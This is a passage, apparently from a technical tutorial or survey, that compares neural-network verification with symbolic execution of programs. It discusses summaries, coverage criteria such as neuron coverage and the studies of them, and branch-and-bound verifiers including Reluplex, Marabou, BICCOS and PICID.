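The summary of `is_positive` has two cases: x > 0, where the result is 1, and x ≤ 0, where the result is 0. It refers to the function's own input x, so it applies to both calls. The analyser explores two paths through the function instead of four combinations. With ten calls on unrelated inputs, it would still explore two paths instead of 1,024 combinations.

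If a program has n functions with at most b paths each, a search with summaries explores at most nb paths, while a search that treats the program as one long function may explore exponentially many. Godefroid tested the summary method on part of the message parser in oSIP, a C library of about 30,000 lines. The number of runs needed to cover every feasible path grew only linearly with the size of the message.

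A summary can help even if the program calls the function only once. In another of Godefroid's examples, a function looks for a letter in a string of up to n characters, and its caller then checks whether a colon follows. The whole program has 3n − 1 feasible paths, but summaries reduce the number of runs to 2n + 3. For n = 100, that is 203 runs instead of 299. The caller's test has two outcomes, and the solver needs only one position of the letter for each. Without the summary, the analyser would repeat the test for every position.

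We can apply the same method to the digit network by treating each layer as a function. Each layer has ten ReLUs and at most 1,024 paths, so the three summaries have at most 3,072 cases in total, compared with 2^30 conceivable patterns for the whole network. But the network calls each layer only once, so the summaries are never reused. To prove a property of the output, the solver still has to combine one case from each summary, and there are up to 1,024³ = 2^30 combinations.

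Godefroid points out the same problem for programs. The formula for a summary can grow in proportion to the number of paths, and solving it can take exponential time in the worst case. The method works well when the solver can quickly find one suitable case, which is often harder in a network. The function that finds a letter gives its caller one position, whereas each layer of the digit network passes ten numbers to the next layer, where every neuron generally uses all ten.

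Analysing a function by itself can also produce cases that never arise in the program. Similarly, analysing neuron 4 by itself can produce the case h1 = h2 = 2 with h3 = 0, which never arises in the network. Godefroid therefore recommends starting from the top-level function and summarising others only for the situations in which the program calls them. In a network, identifying those situations requires tracking the phases of earlier layers, which the summaries were meant to avoid.

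Within a single run, ReLU itself is a much better candidate for a summary. The digit network applies it 30 times, and the same two cases describe every call: either z > 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. The analyser can reuse this summary for every call, but the solver then has to resolve 30 two-way choices.

State merging produces the same formula. When two paths meet after an `if`, the analyser joins them into one state, with a disjunction as its path condition and if-then-else expressions for its variables. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (Trabish, Rinetzky and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off as fewer paths but more complex constraints. Joining the phases of every ReLU leaves a single path and moves the case split into the solver. The result is the usual encoding for a constraint solver or, with a 0-or-1 variable for each phase, for a mixed-integer solver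 like the one in Venus.

### Paths that reach a state already covered

Two paths can take different branches and still leave the rest of the program with the same work to do:

```
if x > 0: t = 1
else:     t = 2
print(t)
if y > 5: ...
```

If nothing after `print(t)` reads x or t, both paths behave identically from that point on, so the analyser can drop one of them. *RWset* (Boonstoppel, Cadar and Engler, 2008) describes a method that discards a path if its remaining effects must match those of a path already explored. The method reduced the number of paths by several orders of magnitude on open-source applications and device drivers. *Redundant State Detection for Dynamic Symbolic Execution* (Bugrara and Engler, 2013) describes a method that discards paths before running them if they cannot reach new code, and evaluates it on 66 programs.

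Each layer depends only on the outputs of the layer before it, so earlier values no longer matter once those outputs are known, but the outputs usually still reflect the earlier phases. Under each pattern, they are affine functions of the network's inputs, and different patterns normally give different functions. Hanin and Rolnick prove a version of this for complete networks. If two feasible patterns each have at least one neuron on in every layer, the network's gradient differs between them, except for a set of weights with zero volume. The same reasoning applies if we cut the network off after any layer.

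The exception is a layer in which every neuron is off, because the rest of the network then computes the same constant regardless of the activation pattern in earlier layers. In the running example, neuron 4 is the only neuron in the second layer, and it is off in four of the ten feasible patterns. If more layers followed, a verifier could continue with one of those four and drop the other three. The remaining six patterns each give a different expression for h4, so seven states would be left.

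Whole layers are unlikely to be off in wide networks. If each neuron in a layer of ten were off on half of all inputs, independently of the others, the whole layer would be off on about one input in 1,000. For a layer of 50, it would be about one in 10^15. Real phases are not independent, so these figures only indicate how quickly the chance can shrink as layers widen.

Requiring identical expressions is stricter than necessary. If an analyser has shown that a program is safe from a given point onward whenever t is between 0 and 10, it can drop any later path that reaches that point with t between 3 and 5. Analysts call this state subsumption, because the earlier set of states contains the later one.

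Subsumption works well on the running example. Under the pattern (on, off, off, on), h4 takes every value above 0 and up to 3/2. No other pattern gives h4 a larger value, so this one covers the values of h4 under all six patterns with neuron 4 on. If later layers used only h4 and the property concerned only the output, a verifier could continue with two of the ten patterns, one with neuron 4 on and one with it off.

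The example benefits from having only one neuron in its second layer. In a layer with more neurons, one pattern can cover another only if they agree on every phase in that layer, since a neuron that is on has a positive output and one that is off outputs 0. A layer of ten neurons can therefore split the patterns into as many as 1,024 groups. Even within a group, the outputs under each pattern form a polytope in up to ten dimensions, and one pattern covers another only if its polytope contains the other's.

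### Remembering why a path was safe

Interpolation lets an analyser drop more paths by recording only the reason why an earlier path was safe. Consider:

```
t = 0
if x > 0: t = t + 1
if y > 5: t = t + 2
assert t < 10
```

The analyser first takes the true side of the first `if` and explores both sides of the second. It then works backwards from the assertion and finds that the remaining code is safe whenever t < 8 before the second `if`. The path with x ≤ 0 reaches that point with t = 0 instead of t = 1, but this difference doesn't affect whether the assertion holds, so the analyser drops the path.

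The saving grows quickly with the number of branches. If thirty such `if` statements each add 1 to t and the program then asserts t < 100, the analyser explores only 31 paths instead of about a billion, and it stops most of them early.

The same reasoning works on a network when the property leaves enough slack. For example, to prove z4 ≤ 2, it is enough to show h1 + h2 − h3 ≤ 5/2. In a deeper network, a similar condition on one layer could cover all the later layers, and different earlier patterns might all satisfy it.

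But checking the condition takes more computation in the network than in the program, where the analyser only had to look at t. The network's condition usually involves every neuron in the layer, so the verifier has to bound a weighted sum over each earlier region. A simple condition may also be too strict, because the set of layer outputs that lead to a safe result is generally a union of many polytopes, and a single inequality or box may leave out most of it.

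### Sharing proofs between inputs

Verifiers often check the same network around many different inputs, which creates opportunities for reuse that a single run lacks. Suppose we want to prove z4 > −1 in the running example for inputs between 0.6 and 1. The first layer then gives h1 and h2 between 0.6 and 1, and h3 between 0.2 and 1. Instead of proving the property only for those ranges, we can prove it for a slightly larger box:

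h1 and h2 between 0.5 and 1.2, h3 between 0 and 1.4.

The lowest possible z4 in this box is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.4 − 0.5 = −0.9, so the property holds. Suppose we need the same property for inputs between 0.5 and 1.1. The first layer gives h1 and h2 between 0.5 and 1.1, and h3 between 0 and 1.2. These ranges are all inside the box, so the earlier proof applies and we don't have to analyse neuron 4 again.

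The box acts as a summary of the later layers, and separate verification problems take the place of separate calls. The box would save more work in a network with many layers after it, so placing it later reduces the saving. Enlarging the box makes it useful for more inputs but also makes the proof harder. For inputs between 0 and 0.4, for example, h1 can be 0, which lies outside the box, so the verifier has to start again even though the property is still true.

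### Sharing proofs between networks

Most edits to a program leave most of its functions unchanged. Godefroid, Lahiri and Rubio-González (2011), in *Statically Validating Must Summaries for Incremental Compositional Dynamic Test Generation*, check which summaries remain valid in the new version. The analyser can reuse the valid ones without retesting or recomputing them, and the check takes much less computation than running new tests.

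Retraining a network usually changes every weight a little. But if an engineer retrains only the last layer, the earlier layers don't change, so any exact summary of them remains valid. This is the closest match to a program edit that affects one function.

When all the weights change, a proof can still hold if it has enough slack. In the running example, suppose each of neuron 4's three weights and its bias changes by at most δ. Since h1 and h2 are at most 2 and h3 is at most 3, z4 changes by at most (2 + 2 + 3 + 1)δ = 8δ. The original z4 is at most 3.5, so if the property requires z4 ≤ 4, the old proof is enough as long as δ is at most 0.0625. Changes to earlier layers are harder to allow for because later weights can magnify them.

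A verifier can also reuse the way it divided the old problem. Suppose branch and bound finished with 1,000 parts, each defined by the phases of certain neurons. Those parts still cover every input to a retrained network of the same shape, because each neuron is still either on or off. The verifier can therefore start by computing 1,000 new bounds, one for each part, whereas the original search computed 1,999 because it also bounded the 999 larger parts that it later split. If the new weights make some of the 1,000 bounds too loose, the verifier splits only those parts further.

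## Why code coverage gives no guidance

If merging, slicing and summaries still leave too many paths, a program analyser has to choose which ones to explore first. Many tools choose by code coverage, the share of the program that tests have run. Statement coverage counts the statements that tests have executed, and branch coverage counts the branch directions they have taken. KLEE, for example, prioritises states that are close to an unexecuted instruction or have recently reached new code.

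This preference exists because a fault in a line of code has no effect until a test runs that line. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only if its input is the number 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has about one chance in four billion of triggering the failure. A coverage-guided analyser detects that no test has entered the failing branch and uses its solver to find an input that does.

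Even in a program, full branch coverage can leave most paths untried. If a program makes thirty independent byte checks, one input that passes every check and one that fails every check are enough to cover both sides of every branch, but they try only two of about a billion paths. Coverage is a better guide when the checks are nested. A parser that makes thirty checks and rejects a file at the first wrong byte needs 31 inputs for full branch coverage, and any input that passes one more check than earlier inputs did reaches new code.

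### A few inputs run all the code

A ReLU network has no nested code to reach, because every path passes through every neuron. The slides *testing DNN* write each ReLU as code that sets the output to 0 and then overwrites it if the pre-activation is positive. In the running example written this way, the single input (1, 1) executes every statement, because it turns every neuron on.

One more input, (−1, −1), completes branch coverage. It turns every neuron off, so together with (1, 1) it exercises both sides of all four branches. These two inputs cover only two of the ten feasible activation patterns, but no uncovered code remains, so coverage can't guide a search toward the other eight.

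Full branch coverage can miss a violation that occurs under an unexplored pattern. Suppose the property to prove is z4 ≤ 1. Under the pattern of (1, 1), z4 is 1/2 everywhere, and under the pattern of (−1, −1) it is −1/2 everywhere. A symbolic executor could analyse both patterns completely, reach full branch coverage and find no violation. But the property fails at (2, −1), which has a different pattern and gives z4 = 1.5.

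As a network grows, the number of conceivable activation patterns increases much faster than the number of branches. Suppose each of the 30 neurons in Gopinath and colleagues' digit network were on for half of all images, independently of the others. Ten random images would then have a 94% chance of taking both sides of all 30 branches, but they could cover at most ten of the 2^30 conceivable patterns.

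Real neurons are less evenly balanced, so some branch sides may stay uncovered for longer. If a neuron has been off on every test so far, a coverage-guided search will look for an input that turns it on. The neuron may be stable, in which case no such input exists. If one does exist, finding it adds a single pattern and doesn't help the search choose which pattern to try next.

Code coverage also directs testing at the code, but a network's wrong answers usually come from its trained weights. The line that computes max(0, z) is the same for every neuron and is normally correct. The combined effect of the weights depends on the whole activation pattern.

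All of this follows from the structure of the program, so we don't need an experiment to show it. Whether another coverage measure can guide a search through a network is an empirical question, and researchers have proposed and tested many such measures.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. For a test set T and a network with N neurons,

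neuron coverage = (number of neurons with output above t for some input in T) / N.

With t = 0, neuron coverage is the share of ReLUs that at least one test has turned on. Branch coverage would also require a test that turns each ReLU off. In the running example, the single input (1, 1) achieves 100% neuron coverage. On larger networks, a few inputs can come close. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly full neuron coverage.

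A higher threshold makes the target harder to reach. Pei and colleagues set t to 0.75, rescaling outputs to lie between 0 and 1 where layers had different ranges, and ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks, three for each kind of data:

| Data | Code coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7–33.1% |
| Photographs | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Driving video | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
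| PDF files | 100% | 17.3–19.8% |
| Android apps | 100% | 10–28.6% |

The code coverage column confirms the structural argument. Code coverage counts lines of Python, and one line can apply ReLU to a whole layer. For most of the networks, a single input was enough to reach 100%.

The low figures for neuron coverage depend heavily on the threshold t. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured coverage on sets of 100 images for eight networks. The average was 85.6% with t = 0, 22.8% with t = 0.2, 4.8% with t = 0.5 and 1.2% with t = 0.75. A ReLU changes phase only where its pre-activation is 0, so an input that raises a neuron's output above 0.75 need not enter a new activation region.

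Pei and colleagues also offered evidence that neuron coverage reflects what a network has learned. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. A test set with more kinds of digit should therefore activate more neurons.

DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It starts from an image that several networks label the same way, then changes the image to make one network label it differently from the rest while also activating a neuron that no test has activated yet. In three trials on digit images, adding the coverage goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point, but the number of disagreements between networks fell by about 10–14%, for instance from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues consider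 this worthwhile because the resulting images were more diverse, and a large number of disagreements may all have the same cause. But they measured diversity by how much each image differed from its starting image, so images that had all changed greatly in the same way would still count as diverse.

One measure in DeepGauge, a later set of criteria, divides the range of values that a neuron takes during training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). Another checks whether any test produces a value outside that range. Both are harder to satisfy than neuron coverage, but both are still computed for each neuron separately.

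### Criteria modelled on MC/DC

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a stricter standard for testing programs. If a decision combines several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For `if a > 0 and b > 0`, three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only `a > 0` fails, and one where only `b > 0` fails.

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted this idea to networks, treating the neurons of one layer as the conditions for each neuron in the next. Their sign-sign coverage considers every pair made up of an earlier neuron and a later neuron in consecutive layers. Two tests cover the pair if:

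- the earlier neuron changes phase between the two tests,
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its phase, and
- the later neuron changes phase.

Their three other criteria replace one or both of the phase changes with a sufficiently large change in value.

The running example has three such pairs, and four inputs cover them all. At (0.2, 0.2), neurons 1 and 2 are on and neurons 3 and 4 are off. Each of the other inputs changes the phase of one first-layer neuron, and neuron 4 turns on:

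| Input | First-layer neuron that changes phase | z4 |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.5 |

These four inputs cover four of the ten patterns, twice as many as branch coverage required, but testing them still misses the violation of z4 ≤ 1 at (2, −1). That input has the same pattern as (1, −1). A symbolic analysis of the whole pattern would find the violation, but a test at (1, −1) checks only that point.

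The digit network has 200 pairs between consecutive hidden layers, so sign-sign coverage needs at most 400 tests, two per pair, if every pair can be covered. It is much more demanding than neuron coverage but takes far fewer tests than checking 2^30 patterns. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) ranks it as weaker than safety coverage, an earlier criterion similar to covering every path through a program.

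### Whether coverage tracks faults

Most studies of these criteria use adversarial examples as faults. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make the network give the wrong answer. Early results seemed encouraging because adding adversarial examples to a test set tended to raise its coverage.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. A tool that searches for adversarial examples could therefore find them almost anywhere, so its success would be weak evidence that coverage is useful.

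Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage helps to find faults. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard methods for making adversarial examples. To raise coverage, they added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across a layer. They varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets for eight networks that recognise digits, classify photographs or steer a car.

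They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with the share of altered images that fooled the network, for each of the 64 combinations of eight networks, two attack methods and four thresholds. The correlation was strongly positive in only two combinations and negative in 33. It also varied with the attack. For one digit network with t = 0.2, it was 0.76 under one attack and −0.16 under the other. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher.

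This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating adversarial examples, but weaker evidence against using it to measure existing tests, because the added term competes with the attack. As the term's weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the attack's average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some of the negative correlations may reflect this competition. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

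Measuring coverage on test sets with different shares of adversarial images avoids much of this problem. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) did this for sign-sign coverage, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images on one photograph classifier. Sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage (rank correlation −0.54). Sign-sign coverage takes so much computation that the experiment was limited to this network and one attack, but five simpler criteria in the main study also showed no clear positive correlation. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) likewise found that neuron coverage, several DeepGauge measures and two newer criteria were poor indicators of fault detection.

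### Replies and newer criteria

Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research on ordinary software in which code coverage did not correlate with finding defects either, yet programmers still use it. But programmers can at least inspect an unexecuted line and decide what input should reach it. *NPC* (2022) notes that it is unclear whether activating more neurons captures more of a network's behaviour. It proposes neuron path coverage, which tries to measure the decision logic that a network uses on given inputs.

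Other researchers criticized the older criteria for treating neurons separately and reducing continuous outputs to a few states. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced neural coverage (NLC), which measures how much the neuron outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. It reported that NLC correlates with both the diversity of a test set and its ability to reveal faults.

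Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found serious problems with NLC. Adding tests can lower it. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC avoids this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so the score barely reflected the other layers.

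Kim and colleagues also question the usual way of testing coverage criteria. A test set of only unusual cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, just as one failing test of a program may run little of its code. They recommend using a wider range of faults, including mistakes that researchers deliberately introduce into a network. On this view, the negative results for adversarial examples leave open whether coverage helps find ordinary errors.

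The most recent study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested seven coverage criteria on five transformer language models, which are not plain ReLU networks. The criteria reflected the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. But erroneous inputs raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, which suggests that most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples (the abstract reports a gain of 4.56%, the introduction 3.35%). Coverage may therefore help testers assemble a varied test set, but there is little evidence that it helps them find faults.

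Counting activation patterns would match the structure of a ReLU network more closely. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests basing new criteria on patterns, after finding that many existing criteria are insensitive to defects. But there are too many patterns to use as targets. Even 10,000 test images would cover less than 0.001% of the digit network's 2^30 conceivable patterns, and a simple count gives every new pattern equal weight. A verifier has to account for all feasible patterns anyway to prove a property, so it is more useful to choose each split by how much it is likely to tighten the bound on the output.

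## Choosing neurons to split and learning from conflicts

A verifier can choose each split by its effect on the bound only if it can take the neurons in any order. Programs rarely allow this:

```
if x > 0:
    y = x - 3
    if y > 0: ...
```

When x ≤ 0, the inner test never runs and y may not have a value. An analyser that started with the inner test would need a third case for runs that never reach it, and with an input-dependent loop it could not determine the number of tests in advance. Symbolic execution therefore usually decides branches in execution order. State merging relaxes this order by giving a solver the whole formula, but the formula must encode the conditions under which the program reaches each test.

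Every ReLU neuron in a network is either on or off for a given input, so splitting on any neuron gives two cases that together cover every input. A verifier can split on a neuron in the last layer first, and it may never have to split on some of the others.

It can do this even though a later pre-activation has no single formula in the inputs until the earlier phases are fixed. In the running example, z4 = h1 + h2 − h3 − 1/2 under every pattern, so "neuron 4 is off" is always the linear inequality h1 + h2 − h3 ≤ 1/2. The verifier keeps h1, h2 and h3 as variables and limits each undecided one with linear inequalities, as Planet does. This relaxation includes some values the network can't produce, so the bounds may be too loose.

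### Branch and bound on the running example

Suppose we want to prove that z4 never exceeds 1.6 when both inputs lie between −2 and 2. The true maximum is 1.5, reached for instance at (2, −1), so the property holds by only 0.1.

Treating h1, h2 and h3 as independent gives a bound of 3.5. The linear relaxation is tighter. It requires h3 to be at least 0 and at least x1 + x2 − 1, and it limits h1 to x1/2 + 1 and h2 to x2/2 + 1. Adding these up gives

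z4 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 3/2 − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1),

which is largest when x1 + x2 = 1, where it equals 2. At (1/2, 1/2), for example, the relaxation allows h1 and h2 to be 1.25, although both are really 0.5. Since 2 is more than 1.6, the verifier has to split.

Splitting on neuron 1 replaces its relaxation with an exact formula in each part. If the neuron is off, h1 = 0. If it is on, h1 = x1. The full search is short:

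| Part of the input region | Upper bound on z4 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 2 | Split on neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 off | 1.5 | Proved |
| Neuron 1 on | 2 | Split on neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 1.5 | Proved |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 on | 0.5 | Proved |

In the last row, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and h3 is at least x1 + x2 − 1 whether neuron 3 is on or off. The inputs therefore cancel in the bound on z4, which gives z4 ≤ 1/2. The verifier never splits neuron 3 or neuron 4, and its three finished parts cover all ten feasible activation patterns.

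The order of splits matters even here. If the verifier splits on neuron 3 first and tightens the input ranges after each split, the bound drops to 1.5 in the part with neuron 3 on but stays at 2 in the part with it off. The second part then needs splits on neurons 1 and 2, so the search computes seven bounds instead of five. Splitting on neuron 4 first is also wasteful, because the part with neuron 4 on still has a bound of 2. The part with it off is already safe, since z4 is at most 0 there.

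A poor choice near the start of a large search wastes much more time, because the verifier may have to do nearly the same work on both sides of the split.

### Splitting only when repairs fail

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, postpones splitting by first searching for a violating input. It extends the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm that moves from one trial solution to another until every inequality holds. Reluplex also allows the trial solution to break the rule h = max(0, z) temporarily, then repairs the broken ReLUs one at a time.

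In one example from the Reluplex paper, the input x is between 0 and 1, the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and Reluplex must determine whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. With the second ReLU still at 0, the first must output 0.5, so Reluplex raises that neuron's pre-activation to 0.5, and then x to 0.5. The second pre-activation becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0. Every rule now holds, so x = 0.5 is a suitable input, and Reluplex found it without splitting on either neuron.

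Some repairs undo earlier ones, so the search could loop. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on one only when its count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Between repairs, it tightens the bounds on all variables, which can determine whether more ReLUs are active or inactive.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the 300 ReLUs settled the rest. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property. For one property, the average was 47, and a full binary tree of that depth would have over 100 trillion leaves. The solver made about 1.5 million splits for that property over 41 networks, or roughly 37,000 per network.

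Splitting late also helped Reluplex outperform general-purpose solvers. On eight simple queries about two of the networks, Gurobi solved three within about a second and exceeded the four-hour limit on the other five. According to its logs, only those five needed case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

### Scoring the candidates

Most later verifiers compute a bound first and split a neuron as soon as the bound fails to settle the property, so they need a quick way to rank the unstable neurons. BaBSR, a widely used heuristic, estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the output bound, using a fast approximation instead of a full bound calculation.

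The relaxation in the running example shows why such an estimate is possible. At z1 = 0, it allows h1 to be 1 instead of 0, and h1 enters z4 with weight 1, so neuron 1 can add up to 1 to the bound. Neuron 2 can add the same amount. h3 enters with weight −1, so the upper bound uses the smallest h3 that the relaxation allows, which is exactly max(0, z3), and neuron 3's relaxation therefore adds nothing. A score based on these errors would favour neurons 1 and 2, and splitting those led to the shorter search.

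Marabou, a verifier that several Reluplex researchers helped build, also has a heuristic called pseudo-impact. It estimates how much splitting on a neuron would reduce the total violation of the ReLU rules in the current trial solution.

Scores that are quick to compute can fail to reflect what happens after the split. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the usual heuristic in the verifier α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR to make a shortlist, then tries each candidate split and computes the resulting bounds. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two levels of trial splits. Because the trials take time, the method uses them only near the top of the search, where a bad choice affects the most work.

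Marabou scores a trial split by how many other neurons it settles. If one side of the split settles a neurons and the other settles b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that settles nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, while one that settles five on each side scores about 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because the verifier has to finish both sides.

A trial can also produce a fact that holds without any split. If neuron B must be on whether neuron A is on or off, then B is on for every input that matters, and the verifier never has to split on it.

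The benefits varied widely between benchmarks. With BaBSR as the base heuristic, lookahead raised the number of problems that Marabou solved from 30 to 47 on 235 problems about inputs with given activation patterns. With pseudo-impact, it raised the number from 82 to 94 on 120 problems about networks used in computer systems. On three larger digit networks, the change ranged from three fewer problems solved to six more. The gain from 30 to 47 also depended on a depth parameter. Davis and colleagues tried six values, and with four of them Marabou solved only 36 problems.

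In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead solved only two more problems across six sets of image classifiers, but it reduced the average time by 15–24% on the problems that needed branch and bound. In one Marabou example, the extra work slowed down an easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds but sped up a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

### What a conflict records

A good heuristic reduces the number of parts, but a basic branch-and-bound search still doesn't record why each finished part was safe. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, a SAT solver records the set as a conflict and never tries it again. Neuron phases are also true-or-false choices, so a verifier can do the same.

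In verification, the search is for an input that violates the property, so a conflict is a set of phases that no violating input can have. The activation pattern it describes may still be feasible. In the running example, "neuron 1 off" is a conflict for the property z4 ≤ 1.6. Many inputs turn neuron 1 off, but none of them makes z4 exceed 1.6.

Reluplex makes limited use of this idea. If it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that depends only on the first five, it undoes the last three at once, because trying their other sides would lead to the same contradiction. This saves work only in the current branch of the search.

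Recording the full set of phases for each finished part as a conflict does not help the verifier search the rest of the same tree. Any two finished parts lie on opposite sides of some split, so they disagree about at least one neuron, and neither can contain the other's full set of phases. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) point out this problem in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* and solve it by removing unnecessary phases.

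Take the slower search that splits on neuron 3 first, and suppose it explores the side with neuron 3 off before the other side. It finishes three parts there, and in each of them the phase of neuron 3 turns out to be unnecessary:

| Phases in the finished part | Phases that are enough | Bound from those phases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 off, 1 off | 1 off | 1.5 |
| 3 off, 1 on, 2 off | 2 off | 1.5 |
| 3 off, 1 on, 2 on | 1 on, 2 on | 0.5 |

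The first two short conflicts imply that a violating input must turn on neurons 1 and 2, and the last implies that it can't turn on both. The property therefore holds everywhere, and the verifier can skip the side with neuron 3 on. Skipping that side saves only one bound calculation here, and checking the shorter conflicts could take three. In a large search, though, the skipped side might contain thousands of parts.

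### Why conflicts can be long

A conflict with k phases excludes a fraction 1/2^k of the conceivable activation patterns. With three phases that is one in eight, and with 20 it is about one in a million. A long conflict also rarely applies elsewhere in the search, because all of its phases have to occur there too.

Networks tend to produce long conflicts because a bound is often the sum of many small effects. Suppose a part becomes safe once its bound has fallen by 1, and each of 12 fixed phases lowers the bound by 0.1. The total reduction is 1.2, so the verifier can drop any two phases but must keep the other ten. If one phase lowered the bound by 1, the verifier could drop the other 11. Real effects don't simply add up, but dense layers often resemble the first case, as with the earlier neuron that summed 100 outputs.

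Shortening is therefore most effective when the bound is well past its target, or when a few phases account for most of the improvement in the bound. Tighter bounds also help, because fewer phases are then needed to prove the same part safe.

### BICCOS cuts

The method of Zhou and colleagues, called BICCOS, turns each conflict into a linear inequality, or cut. As in Venus, δ is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. For the conflict "neurons 1 and 2 on, neuron 3 off", the cut is

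δ1 + δ2 − δ3 ≤ 1.

The left side equals 2 for the forbidden combination and at most 1 for the other seven. In general, the sum of the δ's for the neurons that are on in the forbidden combination, minus the sum for those that are off, must be at most one less than the number that are on.

A cut can help before the verifier has split on any of the neurons in the cut. The relaxation allows values between 0 and 1, such as δ1 = δ2 = 0.8 and δ3 = 0.1. These values make the left side of the cut 1.5, so the cut excludes this combination and may tighten the output bound. A plain list of forbidden phases would have no effect until the verifier had fixed some of them.

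To shorten a conflict, BICCOS measures how much the bound improved when the search added each phase. It drops some of the phases with the smallest improvements, except those the bound calculation still uses, and recomputes the bound. If the part is still safe, the shorter conflict is valid and BICCOS tries to shorten it further. It can also merge conflicts. For example, if two conflicts together show that neuron 1 can't be on whether neuron 2 is on or off, neuron 1 must be off.

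Cuts also change the best order of search. In ordinary branch and bound, no part affects another, so exploring deep parts first does no harm. BICCOS explores shallow parts first because they fix fewer phases and so give shorter conflicts. Before the main search, it grows several small trees with different splits. A conflict from one tree can apply in another even without shortening, because the two trees need not disagree about any of its neurons.

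On image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, BICCOS proved 125 properties in the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 140 in TinyImageNet, compared with 119 and 135 for the same verifier without cuts. At most 168 and 157 were provable, so BICCOS closed about an eighth of the gap on CIFAR-100 and nearly a quarter on TinyImageNet. On a smaller network trained to resist adversarial examples, the share of images with a proof rose from 47.5% to 54.5%, with an upper limit of 65%.

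### Reading a conflict from a proof

PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a verifier built on Marabou, shortens conflicts without guessing which phases to drop. It uses Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply some of them by positive numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. The multipliers form a certificate, and any inequality with a multiplier of 0 wasn't needed for the proof.

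Consider the part of the running example with neurons 3 and 1 off. To look for a violation, the verifier assumes z4 ≥ 1.6. It can then combine three facts:

- h1 ≤ 0, because neuron 1 is off.
- h2 ≤ 2, because x2 is at most 2.
- h3 ≥ 0, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

Together they give z4 ≤ 0 + 2 − 0 − 1/2 = 1.5, which contradicts z4 ≥ 1.6. Only the first fact depends on a split, so the conflict is "neuron 1 off". If a fact came from an earlier deduction, PICID traces that deduction back to the splits it depends on.

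The certificate doesn't always give the shortest conflict. With neuron 3 off and neurons 1 and 2 on, one valid proof uses x1 + x2 ≤ 1, which holds because neuron 3 is off. The resulting conflict includes neuron 3, although the proof based on h3 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1 doesn't depend on that neuron's phase.

PICID passes its conflicts to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that combines them and derives new phases. On 180 ACAS Xu problems, PICID proved 95 properties, compared with 87 for Marabou. On 540 problems about digit networks, PICID proved 209 properties and Marabou proved 165, but PICID found only 25 violations, compared with 35 for Marabou. PICID also chooses its splits differently from Marabou, so these figures don't isolate the effect of conflicts.

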